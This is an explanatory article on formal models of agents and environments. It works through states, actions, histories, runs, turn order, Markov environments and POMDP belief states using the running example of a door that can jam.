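# Formal models of agents interacting with environments: states, actions and runs

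## The basic model: agents, environments and runs

Formal models of agents and environments describe how an agent, something that makes choices, interacts with its environment one step at a time. The environment is everything outside the agent that matters to the problem. It is in some state, the agent performs an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent acts again. Researchers in artificial intelligence, distributed computing and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) use these models to ask, for instance, whether any agent could be certain of completing a given task, or what one computer in a network can know about the others.

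Wooldridge, in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (1999), proposes defining an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there on its own to meet its design objectives, though he concedes that no definition is generally accepted. One of his examples is a thermostat, which senses whether a room is too cold or warm enough and can turn the heating on or off. Turning the heating on usually warms the room, but may not if, for example, someone has left a door open. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define an agent more broadly as any physical thing that somebody wishes to view in terms of its perceptions and actions. The formal model takes this broader view. It describes only what passes between the agent and its environment, not what the agent consists of or whether it thinks.

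### States, actions, histories and runs

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. It need not include how the environment came to be that way. An action is something the agent can do. At each step, the agent receives an observation, or percept, which may contain less information than the state.

A history is any finite sequence of alternating states (or observations) and actions, beginning with the starting state, then the first action, then the state that followed, and so on. Histories matter because both the agent and the environment may respond to the past as well as the present.

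Two functions generate the behaviour. The agent function assigns an action to every history at which it is the agent's turn, including histories that never occur. The environment function assigns one or more possible next states to every history at which it is the environment's turn. Only one of these states will actually occur.

A run is a sequence of states and actions that a given agent and environment can produce together. The agent function determines each action, and the environment function determines which states are possible. A run is finite if it reaches a point from which nothing can follow, and infinite otherwise.

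### Example: a door that can jam

A door is closed (C), open (O) or jammed (J). An agent in front of it sees which, and can push or wait. The door starts closed. Once it is open or jammed, no further action is possible. While it is closed, the outcome depends on what the agent has already done. (A failed push is one that leaves the door closed.)

| What has happened so far | Action now | Possible next states |
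|---|---|---|
| Anything that leaves the door closed | wait | C |
| No push yet | push | O or C |
| A failed push on the step just before | push | J |
| A failed push, then at least one wait | push | O |

For example, a latch might need a moment to spring back after a shove. A second shove immediately afterwards jams it, while a short pause frees it.

In Wooldridge's account, agents normally have only partial control over their environments, so an action repeated in what look like identical circumstances can have quite different results. Pushing a closed door, for example, may open it, leave it shut or jam it. A designer therefore has to plan for failure.

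Three agents show how runs depend on both the agent and the environment. The first pushes whenever the door is closed. It has two possible runs: the door opens at the first push (C, push, O), or the first push fails and the second jams the door (C, push, C, push, J). The second agent also begins with a push, but after a failed push it waits one step before pushing again. Its two possible runs, (C, push, O) and (C, push, C, wait, C, push, O), both end with the door open. The third agent always waits. Its only run never ends, and the door stays closed throughout.

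Some histories are not runs of any agent at this door. The sequence C, push, J alternates between states and actions, so it is a history, but a first push never jams the door. The first agent may go through the sequence C, push, C, but this is only the beginning of a run because the agent can still act.

### The same definitions in symbols

E stands for the set of states and A for the set of actions. For the door, E = {C, O, J} and A = {push, wait}. The initial state is e₀, here C. A few pieces of standard notation do the rest of the work:

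- f : X → Y means that f is a function from X to Y, a rule that assigns exactly one member of Y to each member of X.
- ℘(X) is the set of all subsets of X, including the empty set ∅. The door has three states, so ℘(E) has eight members: ∅, {C}, {O}, {J}, {C, O}, {C, J}, {O, J} and {C, O, J}.
- X* is the set of all finite sequences of members of X.
- Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. If X is finite, a distribution gives each member a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1.
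- h·a is the history h with the action a added at the end, and h·a·e adds the state e after that.

H_E is the set of histories that end in a state, so that the agent moves next, and H_A is the set of histories that end in an action, so that the environment moves next. The two functions are then

Ag : H_E → A

τ : H_A → ℘(E)

The environment function is usually called τ (tau). It returns a set of states because the result of an action can be uncertain. In the door example, τ(C·push) = {O, C}, τ(C·push·C·push) = {J} and τ(C·push·C·wait·C·push) = {O}. An environment consists of its states, its initial state, the available actions and τ.

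When τ returns a set, it gives the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. If the modeller also knows the probabilities, τ can return a probability distribution instead, and its type becomes τ : H_A → Δ(E). For the first push at the door, this distribution would give O some probability p, C probability 1 − p, and J probability zero. An agent can also randomise its choice of action, with Ag : H_E → Δ(A).

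With these symbols the definition of a run becomes exact. A sequence e₀, a₀, e₁, a₁, e₂, … is a run of Ag in the environment if it starts in the initial state and meets two conditions at every step k:

aₖ = Ag(e₀·a₀·e₁ ⋯ eₖ)

eₖ₊₁ ∈ τ(e₀·a₀·e₁ ⋯ eₖ·aₖ)

The sign ∈ means "is a member of". The sequence must also continue until it terminates, as in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003), where a sequence h has terminated when τ(h·a) = ∅ for every action a. In the door example, this happens exactly when the state is O or J.

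The second agent's longer run shows the conditions at work:

1. The door starts in C, and Ag(C) = push.
2. τ(C·push) = {O, C}. Suppose that the push fails, so the next state is C.
3. Ag(C·push·C) = wait, and τ(C·push·C·wait) = {C}. The door is still closed.
4. Ag(C·push·C·wait·C) = push, and τ now gives {O}. The door opens and the run ends.

Only step 2 leaves anything to the environment. Had the door opened there, the run would have been C, push, O.

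The terminology varies across the literature. Wooldridge's chapter uses "history" for what an agent and its environment produce together, which is a run in the sense above. Laurence and colleagues use "run" for any finite sequence that the environment permits, regardless of the agent. Leuştean's course slides, *Logic for Multiagent Systems* (2024), use it more broadly still, for any finite alternating sequence of states and actions.

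### What the model assumes

The basic model treats time as a series of separate steps. Russell and Subramanian number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note that the definitions can be extended to continuous time, though this complicates the presentation. The assumption suits some environments better than others. In examples Wooldridge takes from another textbook, chess is discrete but taxi driving is continuous, so a modeller has to decide how finely to divide it into steps.

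The agent and the environment also take strict turns, with one action for each new state, whereas real environments keep changing while an agent decides what to do. The usual solution is to include an action that does nothing. Russell and Subramanian let the agent function return a null action while the agent is still deciding, and the environment continues to change. In the door example, "wait" is this action, and letting a step pass can determine whether the next push succeeds. Anything else that happens in the environment, such as other people using the door, has to be included in what τ permits after the agent's latest action.

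An agent's set of actions stays the same throughout, although some actions may be unavailable in some situations. In Wooldridge's example, "lift table" is possible only if the table is light enough. Laurence and colleagues handle this through τ, which gives the empty set for an action the agent cannot perform. Their sets of states and actions are also finite, which matters when searching the possibilities by computer.

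Finally, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and only forwards in time. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, a 2009 paper on learning agents, explicitly requires that an action have no influence on what the agent perceived earlier. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes demonstration software for such agents, calls the separation of agent from environment "dualistic" and acknowledges that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. If a robot breaks its arm on the jammed door, for example, the model cannot represent the damage unless the modeller counts the arm as part of the environment.

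### Where the model comes from

Mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to constructing agents until the mid to late 1980s, according to Wooldridge and Jennings's *Intelligent agents* (1995). Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson devoted chapter 13 of their textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) to agent architecture. Its section titles, listed in ProofWiki's *Book:Michael R. Genesereth/Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, start with "tropistic" agents, which respond only to the present, and "hysteretic" agents, which carry something over from the past, and end with "deliberate" agents. Later writers took the abstract model from there. Russell and Subramanian cite the book and call their own version "fairly standard". They used it to study which program does best on a given computer when the agent may not have time to compute the best action. Their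 example is a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Wooldridge also based his 1999 chapter, written for designers of software agents, on Genesereth and Nilsson. In that chapter, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The version in his later textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, which Leuştean's slides follow, lets the next state depend on the whole history, as the door requires. Laurence and colleagues use this wider version to study the "agent design problem", which asks whether any agent is certain to accomplish a given task in a given environment, and how hard it is to find out.

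Researchers in distributed computing and general reinforcement learning also work with histories and runs, for their own reasons. Halpern and Moses studied networks of computers in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990; first version 1984). Engineers commonly argue that once a sender has received an acknowledgement, it knows that its message arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses wanted to give "knows" an exact meaning in such arguments, so they identified a system with the set of all its possible runs. Their counterpart of the agent function is a protocol, which determines the messages a processor sends based on its own history. In general reinforcement learning, the environment is unknown and the agent has to learn how to act in it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an environment as a function from a history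 and an action to a probability distribution over percepts, each of which combines an observation with a numerical reward. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's problem as finding a policy (an agent function that may randomise) with the highest expected total reward. The theoretical solution in this field is AIXI, an idealised agent that estimates the unknown environment by Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. Histories in this literature begin with an action because the agent moves first. In that style, a history of the door would omit the initial C and start with the first push or wait.

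## Histories that end in a state and histories that end in an action

The last item of a history shows whether the agent or the environment moves next, so Ag takes only histories in H_E as input and τ takes only histories in H_A. In the door example, C and C·push·C are in H_E, while C·push and C·push·C·wait are in H_A. Every history here begins with the starting state, so histories in H_E have an odd number of items and those in H_A have an even number, which means no history is in both sets.

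Ag is undefined at C·push because two actions in a row would break the alternation. τ is undefined at C because the agent has not yet taken an action for the environment to respond to. Adding an action to a history in H_E gives a history in H_A, and adding a state to a history in H_A gives one in H_E, so the two functions can alternate until nothing can follow.

A prefix of a run is any part of it that starts at the beginning. The two conditions for a run apply to alternate prefixes. Ag fixes the next action after a prefix in H_E, and τ limits which states can follow a prefix in H_A.

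### Generating the runs of one agent

Of the three agents at the door, the persistent agent always pushes, the patient agent waits one step after a failed push before trying again, and the idle agent always waits. The table lists every prefix of the patient agent's two runs.

| Prefix | Kind | Function that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | H_E | Ag | push |
| C·push | H_A | τ | {O, C} |
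| C·push·O | H_E | none | the run has ended |
| C·push·C | H_E | Ag | wait |
| C·push·C·wait | H_A | τ | {C} |
| C·push·C·wait·C | H_E | Ag | push |
| C·push·C·wait·C·push | H_A | τ | {O} |
| C·push·C·wait·C·push·O | H_E | none | the run has ended |

The runs C·push·O and C·push·C·wait·C·push·O share the prefixes C and C·push. They diverge after C·push, the only history in the table with more than one possible continuation. If the agent is deterministic, runs can diverge only after histories that end in an action (H_A), because Ag assigns exactly one action to each history that ends in a state (H_E). If the agent randomises, runs can diverge after either kind of history.

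### Wooldridge's two versions

Wooldridge's 1999 chapter does without the two sets of histories. In the letters used here, its functions are

action : E* → A

env : E × A → ℘(E)

The agent's input is the sequence of states so far, without the actions in between. In the later version, both functions take full histories, as Ag and τ do.

The difference is large for the environment, because the 1999 version has only one value of env(C, push), which applies to every push at a closed door. This value would have to be {O, C, J} to cover every result of a push. But then C·push·J would be a run, even though a first push never jams the door. The patient agent's last push could also jam it. In the later version, C·push and C·push·C·push are different histories, so τ can give them different results.

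For a deterministic agent, the difference hardly matters, because the agent can work out its own past actions from the states. Suppose that the patient agent has seen C, C, C. Its first action must have been Ag(C), which is push. The history therefore began C·push·C, and its second action must have been Ag(C·push·C), which is wait. So the full history is C·push·C·wait·C, and the agent now pushes. The same calculation works for any deterministic agent:

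a₀ = Ag(e₀)

a₁ = Ag(e₀·a₀·e₁)

a₂ = Ag(e₀·a₀·e₁·a₁·e₂)

Each line depends only on the states and the actions from the lines above it. The patient agent in the 1999 style is therefore action(C) = push, action(C, C) = wait and action(C, C, C) = push, and it opens the door in the same two ways.

The textbook section *Agents and Environments* relies on this fact without stating it. It defines an agent's history at time t as its percepts up to and including t, together with the commands it issued before t. A "transduction" is a function from this history to the command at time t. The section then concludes that a transduction is a function from percepts to commands. This leaves the earlier commands out of the input, which is legitimate because the earlier percepts determine them.

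The argument fails if the agent randomises. Suppose that an agent tosses a fair coin in front of the closed door, pushes on heads and waits on tails, and then finds the door still closed. It has seen C, C. If it can use only these states, it cannot tell whether it waited or its push failed. The right next move depends on which happened, because a first push may open the door but another push after a failed one jams it.

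If a first push opens the door with probability p, the probability that this agent has pushed and failed, given that it has seen C, C, is

½(1 − p) / (½(1 − p) + ½) = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

With p = ½ this is one third, so an immediate push would jam the door one time in three. The agent could wait another step, after which a push cannot jam the door in either case, but that wait would be wasted if it had already waited the first time. An agent whose input includes its own actions does not have this problem. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) allows agents to randomise, and its agent function takes the full sequence of percepts and actions.

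### How a run ends

Writers differ on what ends a run. When the patient agent's first push opens the door, the main conventions produce different sequences:

- In course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018), a run ends when τ returns the empty set after an action. The slides gloss this as "Game over." The agent still has to choose something once the door is open, so if it chooses to wait, the run is C·push·O·wait.
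- For Laurence and colleagues, a run ends in a state from which no action leads anywhere. The run is C·push·O. The agent function then returns a special symbol, ⊗, which means that the agent has no allowable actions.
- Leuştean accepts two endings. A run can end after an action, when τ returns the empty set, or in a state, when the agent returns the action null. The result is C·push·O if the agent returns null at the open door, and C·push·O·wait if it waits there.
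- Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that the interaction never stops. To fit this assumption, τ would have to keep the door open whatever the agent does next, for example C·push·O·wait·O·wait·O and so on.

For the open door, the choice is mostly bookkeeping. It matters more when an agent can end a run early. Suppose that the agent's actions included "kick", which is impossible at this door, so that τ(C·kick) = ∅. If an empty result ends the run, the agent would succeed at the task of never jamming the door by choosing to kick, because the run would end at once with the door not jammed.

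Laurence and colleagues rule this out by requiring an agent to choose an allowable action whenever there is one. In a proof about tasks in which the agent has to avoid a bad state, they also deal with the loophole by altering the environment so that a disallowed action leads to the bad state instead of to no state. Majeed keeps one fixed set of actions and mentions three ways to treat an invalid one: the environment can penalise it heavily, replace it with a valid action, or treat it as doing nothing. In his example, a chess player's foot movements normally have no effect on the game.

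The word "null" can also cause confusion. Russell and Subramanian's null action lets time pass while the agent is still deciding, as "wait" does at the door, whereas Leuştean's null ends the run. If "wait" were null in Leuştean's sense, the patient agent's longer run would stop at C·push·C, with the door still closed, and the latch would not have time to spring back. In Wooldridge's 1999 chapter, an agent that chooses by logical deduction returns null when its rules forbid every action, to indicate that it has not selected one.

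Runs that never end cause another difficulty. Leuştean's slides describe the interaction between agent and environment as usually ongoing, yet their formal definition counts only finite, terminated sequences as runs of an agent. The idle agent waits forever, so it has no runs under this definition. The slides also give a "pessimistic" test of success, which an agent passes if all its runs succeed. The idle agent would pass this test for any task, including opening the door, because it has no run on which to fail. If infinite runs are allowed, the idle agent has exactly one run, C·wait·C·wait·C and so on, in which the door never opens, so it fails the test for that task. The 1999 chapter treats such infinite runs as the normal case.

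### Histories that never occur

An agent function on H_E covers far more than the agent will ever encounter. At the door there are six ways to extend a state-ending history by one action and one state, since there are two actions and three states. Counting histories with at most two actions gives 1 + 6 + 36 = 43. The door's rules permit only nine of these:

- with no action: C
- with one action: C·push·O, C·push·C and C·wait·C
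- with two actions: C·push·C·push·J, C·push·C·wait·C, C·wait·C·push·O, C·wait·C·push·C and C·wait·C·wait·C

The patient agent can encounter just four of the nine: C, C·push·O, C·push·C and C·push·C·wait·C. If histories could start from any state, as they can in the slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, the 43 would become 129.

Laurence and colleagues define an agent only on the histories that its environment permits, here the nine histories. Alexander and colleagues require a value for every history that ends in a percept, even one that the agent's own choices make impossible. They adopt this requirement from earlier work and say that it simplifies many definitions.

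One advantage is that the agent does not have to be redefined for each environment. The history C·push·J never occurs at this door, but it could occur at a stiffer one that sometimes jams on the first push. If the agent function already has a value for that history, a designer can test the same agent on both doors and compare the results.

This does not explain why the patient agent needs a value at C·wait·C. No environment can produce that history with this agent, because the agent always pushes first. The value is needed for mathematical convenience. Alexander and colleagues calculate the probability of a history by multiplying in the probability of each new action or percept. One zero factor makes the whole product zero, but the later factors still need values for the formula to be defined.

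The convention also has a cost, which shows up in their construction of a "mixture" of several agents. The mixture behaves as if someone drew one of the agents by lottery at the start and let it act throughout. Its expected total reward is then the weighted average of the rewards that the separate agents would expect. But an agent function has no memory in which to store the result of the lottery, so the mixture has to infer from the history which agent is likely to be acting. For two agents with weights of one half each, the probability that the mixture chooses action a after history h is

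(½P₁(h·a) + ½P₂(h·a)) / (½P₁(h) + ½P₂(h))

P₁(h) is the probability that the first agent would choose all the actions in h if the environment supplied the states in h. P₂(h) is the same probability for the second agent.

In this example, the persistent agent is the first and the patient agent is the second. After C·push·C, both are still possible, since both begin with a push. The persistent agent would now push and the patient agent would wait, so the mixture pushes with probability ½. After C·push·C·wait·C, only the patient agent is possible, because the persistent agent never waits at a closed door. The formula gives ½ ÷ ½ = 1, so the mixture certainly pushes. After C·wait·C, neither agent is possible, and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. The mixture must still be defined there, so Alexander and colleagues add a rule that makes all actions equally likely. They acknowledge that having to cover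 impossible histories complicates this definition.

Values at impossible histories also allow two different agents to be behaviourally equivalent, which Wooldridge defines as having the same runs in every environment. A copy of the patient agent that differs from it only at C·wait·C is a different function, but the two have the same runs in every environment because neither ever waits first. This cannot happen in the 1999 version, where the input is a sequence of states. There is an environment that permits every sequence of states, so two agents that respond differently to some sequence will have different runs in that environment.

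### Who moves first

In the door example, the initial state is given. Alexander and colleagues instead treat it as the environment's first move, so their environment function maps the empty history to a probability distribution over the first percept. Other researchers have the agent act first.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, a paper on how agents and environments influence each other, define the two kinds of history so that either side may start. With E standing for the set of observations, their definitions are

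H_A = (E × A)* ∪ ((A × E)* × A)

H_E = (A × E)* ∪ ((E × A)* × E)

Here × joins an item from one set to an item from the next, the star allows any number of repetitions, including none, and ∪ combines two sets. The first part of H_A contains histories that begin with an observation and end with an action, such as C·push. The second part contains histories that begin and end with an action, such as push·C·push. The histories in H_E end with an observation instead, such as push·C in the first part and C·push·C in the second.

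Because the star allows zero repetitions, the empty history belongs to both sets. Both functions are therefore defined on it, so the modeller has to specify which one supplies the first move. Abel and colleagues let the agent start and call the decision "ultimately benign". Majeed calls the two orders logically equivalent but prefers to let the environment start, because a system usually has a definite starting configuration for the agent to respond to.

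Translating one order into the other is easy. To let the agent go first at the door, a modeller can add a meaningless opening action, "start", changing C·push·O to start·C·push·O without altering anything that happens afterwards.

The order does matter when a requirement compares what the agent and the environment do in the same step. For example, a different door might have a lamp that the environment turns on or off in each step, while the agent pushes or waits. The agent must push exactly when the lamp is on in that step. If the lamp is set first, the agent can look at it and always succeed. If the agent moves first, it has to guess, and an environment that turns the lamp off after every push and on after every wait will make any agent fail in the first step. Even if the lamp were set at random, with on and off equally likely, the agent would match it for ten steps in a row only once in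 1,024 attempts on average.

This is a standard example in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of systems that meet a requirement whatever input they receive. Ehlers (2011), in *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis*, uses it to separate two kinds of strategy. With X for the set of possible inputs and Y for the set of possible outputs, they are

Mealy strategy: f : X⁺ → Y

Moore strategy: f : X* → Y

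X⁺ is the set of nonempty finite input sequences, while X* also includes the empty sequence. A system with a Mealy strategy receives an input before it produces its first output, whereas a system with a Moore strategy must produce its first output before it receives any input, and it remains one input behind. Ehlers notes that only a Mealy strategy can make the output equal the input in every step.

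Moving second is never a disadvantage in this setting, because the system can ignore the latest input and act as a Moore strategy would. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) makes the general point that Mealy strategies can achieve more requirements than Moore strategies, because they let the system know more about its opponent's move.

None of this refutes Abel and colleagues, because the modeller can translate the requirement too. According to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), a Mealy strategy can meet a requirement exactly when a Moore strategy can meet the version in which every output comes one step later. For the lamp, the delayed version is "push in the next step exactly when the lamp is on in this one", which an agent that moves first can meet. Changing the turn order is therefore harmless if the modeller adjusts the requirement to match. A modeller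 who changes the order but keeps the words "in the same step" gives the agent a different and possibly impossible task.

Abel and colleagues make this kind of adjustment in their own mathematics. They use directed information, which measures in bits how much one side's symbols so far reveal about the other side's next symbol, beyond what that other side's own past already reveals. If X moves before Y in each step, the two directions are

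I(X → Y) = the sum, for i from 1 to n, of I(X₁ … Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁)

I(Y ↪ X) = the sum, for i from 2 to n, of I(Y₁ … Yᵢ₋₁ ; Xᵢ | X₁ … Xᵢ₋₁)

On the right, I(U ; V | W) is the information that U and V give about each other once W is known. X's symbol comes before Y's in each step, so the plain arrow includes X's symbol from the current step, while the hooked arrow leaves out Y's.

Suppose that, in a single step, the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push, and the lamp then comes on exactly when the agent has pushed. The directed information is 1 bit from action to lamp and 0 from lamp to action. If we used the plain arrow in both directions, the value from lamp to action would also be 1 bit, wrongly suggesting that the lamp influenced an earlier action.

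In reactive synthesis, the turn order is part of the problem statement. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025), which concerns requirements written in a temporal logic for finite sequences, lists the choice of Mealy or Moore alongside the requirement and the variables each side controls. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) also calls Mealy "environment-first" and Moore "system-first".

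Software tools differ in which side moves first. Among those that Ehlers compared, Anzu used Mealy strategies and Acacia used Moore strategies. Another tool, Lily, can also try to prove that no strategy exists by swapping inputs and outputs and checking whether the environment could force the requirement to fail. The swap also reverses which side moves first, so Lily has to modify the requirement to restore the original order. Spot's tool for finite sequences uses Mealy by default and offers Moore as an option, and its documentation cautions that other tools may have a different default.

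In a physical system, the right order depends partly on how long a step lasts. *Agents and Environments* defines a transduction so that the command at time t can depend on the percept at time t, which lets the agent observe and act within the same step. This is useful when steps are long enough for the agent to react. When steps are shorter than its reaction time, its action can depend only on what it perceived in earlier steps. A robot that needs a fifth of a second to react to the lamp can match it in the same step when steps last a second, but not when they last a hundredth of a second.

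## How the environment determines the next state

The result of an action can be hard to predict for two separate reasons. An environment is non-deterministic if some action, at some point, has more than one possible result. It is history-dependent if the result of an action can depend on more than the current state. The door is both, because a first push may or may not open it, and a second push right after a failed one jams it.

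### Each property on its own

In symbols, an environment is deterministic if τ(h·a) never has more than one member. It is history-independent, or Markov, if for every action a

τ(h·a) = τ(h′·a) whenever h and h′ end in the same state

If τ returns probabilities, the two distributions must be equal. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) state this condition for a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent always sees the current state and receives a numerical reward at each step. Given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward do not depend on earlier states.

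Coin tossing is non-deterministic but not history-dependent. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that chooses one of several coins, some perhaps biased, and sees whether it lands heads or tails. The probabilities depend only on which coin the agent chooses. An agent that does not know the biases can estimate them from earlier tosses, but doing so does not change the probabilities.

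For history dependence without non-determinism, Laurence and colleagues supply an example in one of their proofs. At each step the agent sets one variable to true or false. The state shows which variable comes next, but not how the agent set the earlier ones. After the last variable, the environment moves to a success state ⊤ if the settings make a given logical formula true, and to a failure state ⊥ otherwise. With two variables and the formula "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true", two of the values of τ are

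τ(x₁·true·x₂·true) = {⊥}

τ(x₁·false·x₂·true) = {⊤}

Every action has exactly one result, yet the same action in the same state x₂ fails in one case and succeeds in the other.

Someone who records only the current state and action could mistake this for chance, because "true" in state x₂ sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Recording the earlier action too would remove the uncertainty. But no record of past states and actions can show whether the first push on a door will open it, so that case remains non-deterministic.

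### Turning history into state

A modeller can always rewrite a history-dependent environment as a Markov one by giving it more states. To do this, the modeller groups two state-ending histories together if they end in the same state and the same sequences of further actions and states can follow both. Each group then becomes a state. Without the requirement that the histories end in the same state, an open door and a jammed door would be in the same group, because nothing can follow O or J.

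The new environment is Markov because the current group and the action determine which groups can come next, however the environment reached the current group. Suppose that h and h′ are in the same group, and that action a after h can lead to state e. Since h and h′ have the same possible futures, a can also lead to e after h′, and the same continuations can follow h·a·e and h′·a·e. The two longer histories are therefore in the same group too.

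At the door, the histories that end in C form three groups:

| Markov state | Histories in the group | After "wait" | After "push" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | No push yet | Fresh | Open or strained |
| Strained | A failed push on the step just before | Rested | Jammed |
| Rested | A failed push, then at least one wait | Rested | Open |

With open and jammed, this makes five Markov states. A single push has different possible results in fresh, strained and rested, so the modeller cannot merge any two of these three. Each of the five states contains infinitely many histories, because the agent can wait any number of times before its first push. For example, C, C·wait·C and C·wait·C·wait·C are all fresh, and so is every longer history in which the agent only waits.

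The agent sees only a closed door in all three cases, but if it remembers its own actions, it can work out which case it is in, because this door always starts fresh. For example, after C·push·C·wait·C, the door has gone from fresh to strained to rested.

Laurence and colleagues illustrate history dependence with an environment of six states and four actions in which the agent may not use any action twice. If it reached state e₂ by performing α₀ and then α₂, it cannot use α₂ again to reach e₃. The current state and the set of actions already used determine what can happen next. Four actions have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, so the environment needs at most 6 × 16 = 96 Markov states.

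The order in which the agent used its actions does not matter, so there are only 16 sets of used actions to track, rather than 65 ordered sequences of up to four different actions. There are fewer than 96 Markov states because some combinations never occur. For instance, before the agent has used any action, the environment can only be in its initial state, which rules out five combinations. The upper bound doubles with each extra action, so with 20 actions it would be more than six million.

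In another proof, Laurence and colleagues build an environment in which each new state records a fixed stretch of recent history, up to the last k states and the k − 1 actions between them. At the door, however, no fixed k is enough to predict the next state. For example, a failed push followed by 1,000 waits ends with the same 1,000 actions as 1,001 waits from the start, and the agent sees a closed door throughout both. But the latch is rested in one case and fresh in the other, so a push that is certain to open the door in one case may fail in the other. A record of up to three states would allow 129 different entries, compared with five Markov states, and still would not capture this difference.

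### When no finite set of states is enough

The grouping method can also produce infinitely many states. For example, a door might never jam but have a latch that can build up strain without limit. The latch starts with one unit of strain. Each failed push adds a unit, each wait removes one until none is left, and a push opens the door only when there is no strain. If the agent begins with n failed pushes, it must then wait n + 1 times before a push will work. Different values of n therefore lead to different futures, and n has no upper limit.

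A modeller could take the complete history as the state, which makes any environment Markov. But histories only grow, so, as Majeed points out, an agent would never return to a state it had already experienced.

Whether a finite set is enough can depend on whether τ returns sets or probabilities. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) describes a system that occupies one of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right with equal probability, but the system stays where it is if the move would take it off either end. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position. The agent never sees the position. It sees 1 if it resets the system when the system is already in the rightmost position, and 0 otherwise.

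| Floats since the last reset | Probability that a reset shows 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.375 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.3125 |
| Very many | Close to 0.2 |

The probability falls after every second float and approaches 0.2, the value for a system that is equally likely to be in any of the five positions. Longer sequences of floats therefore keep producing new groups, so no finite number of groups gives exact probabilities. If the modeller only wants to know what is possible, two groups are enough, because a reset must show 1 if it comes straight after another reset and may show 0 or 1 if it comes after one or more floats.

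### Environments with hidden states

Five positions are enough to describe how Littman and colleagues' system works, even though no finite grouping of histories can predict it exactly. This is one reason to put hidden states into the model from the beginning. Russell and Subramanian define an environment in this way. It has a set X of states, an initial state x₀ and two functions:

f_e : A × X → X

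f_p : X → E

The transition function f_e gives the next hidden state. The perceptual filter f_p gives what the agent receives, so E is now a set of observations. (They count the filter as part of the environment, although a modeller could count a sensor as part of the agent.) At each time t,

xₜ₊₁ = f_e(aₜ, xₜ)

eₜ = f_p(xₜ)

For the door, X contains fresh, strained, rested, open and jammed. The filter maps fresh, strained and rested to C, open to O, and jammed to J. The transition function gives f_e(wait, strained) = rested and f_e(push, strained) = jammed.

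The exception is f_e(push, fresh), because a push on a fresh door can end in two ways and f_e returns a single state in Russell and Subramanian's definition. They say the definition extends to non-deterministic environments, and the obvious extension is to let f_e return a set of states or a probability distribution over them.

A modeller could instead keep f_e deterministic and split fresh into two hidden states, "loose" and "stiff". A push opens a loose door and strains a stiff one, while waiting changes neither. The modeller can then express uncertainty about which kind of door the agent faces as a weighted mixture of two environments. If the door is loose with probability 0.6, every run has the same probability as it would with a fresh door that opens with probability 0.6 when pushed, because a door can only receive its first push once.

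The most widely used model with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by six components, here in letters that match the rest of the notation:

- X, the set of hidden states
- A, the set of actions
- T(x, a, x′), the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′
- R(x, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state x
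- E, the set of observations
- Z(x′, a, e), the probability of observing e when action a has led to state x′

Unlike the perceptual filter, Z allows observations to be wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes turns too far and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. The door's observations are always correct, but incomplete, so every value of Z is 0 or 1. An observation could also depend on the state before the action. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this would not let the model describe anything new, because a modeller can get the same effect by adding states.

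### Belief states

An agent in a POMDP usually cannot tell which hidden state it is in. It can, however, keep a belief state b, which gives the probability b(x) of each hidden state x in light of everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation e, the new belief state b′ is

b′(x′) = Z(x′, a, e) × (the sum over all x of T(x, a, x′) b(x)) / Pr(e | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the environment is now in x′, before taking the observation e into account. Multiplying by Z then gives more weight to the states that fit the observation and removes those that contradict it. Dividing by Pr(e | a, b), the total probability of observing e, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

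Suppose somebody may have tried the door just before the agent arrived, so the door starts fresh or strained with probability ½ each. A first push opens a fresh door with probability 0.6. The agent waits one step and then pushes.

| | Fresh | Strained | Rested | Open | Jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After waiting | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After pushing, before looking | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
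| After pushing, if the door is still closed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting turns a strained door into a rested one and leaves a fresh door fresh. The agent sees C in either case, so it learns nothing from this step, but the door can no longer jam on the next push. The door is now rested or fresh with probability 0.5 each. A rested door is certain to open and a fresh one opens with probability 0.6, so the push succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the door stays closed, it must have been fresh, and the failed push has now strained it, so the agent should wait again before the next attempt. Had the agent pushed straight away, the door would have jammed with probability 0.5 and opened with probability only 0.3.

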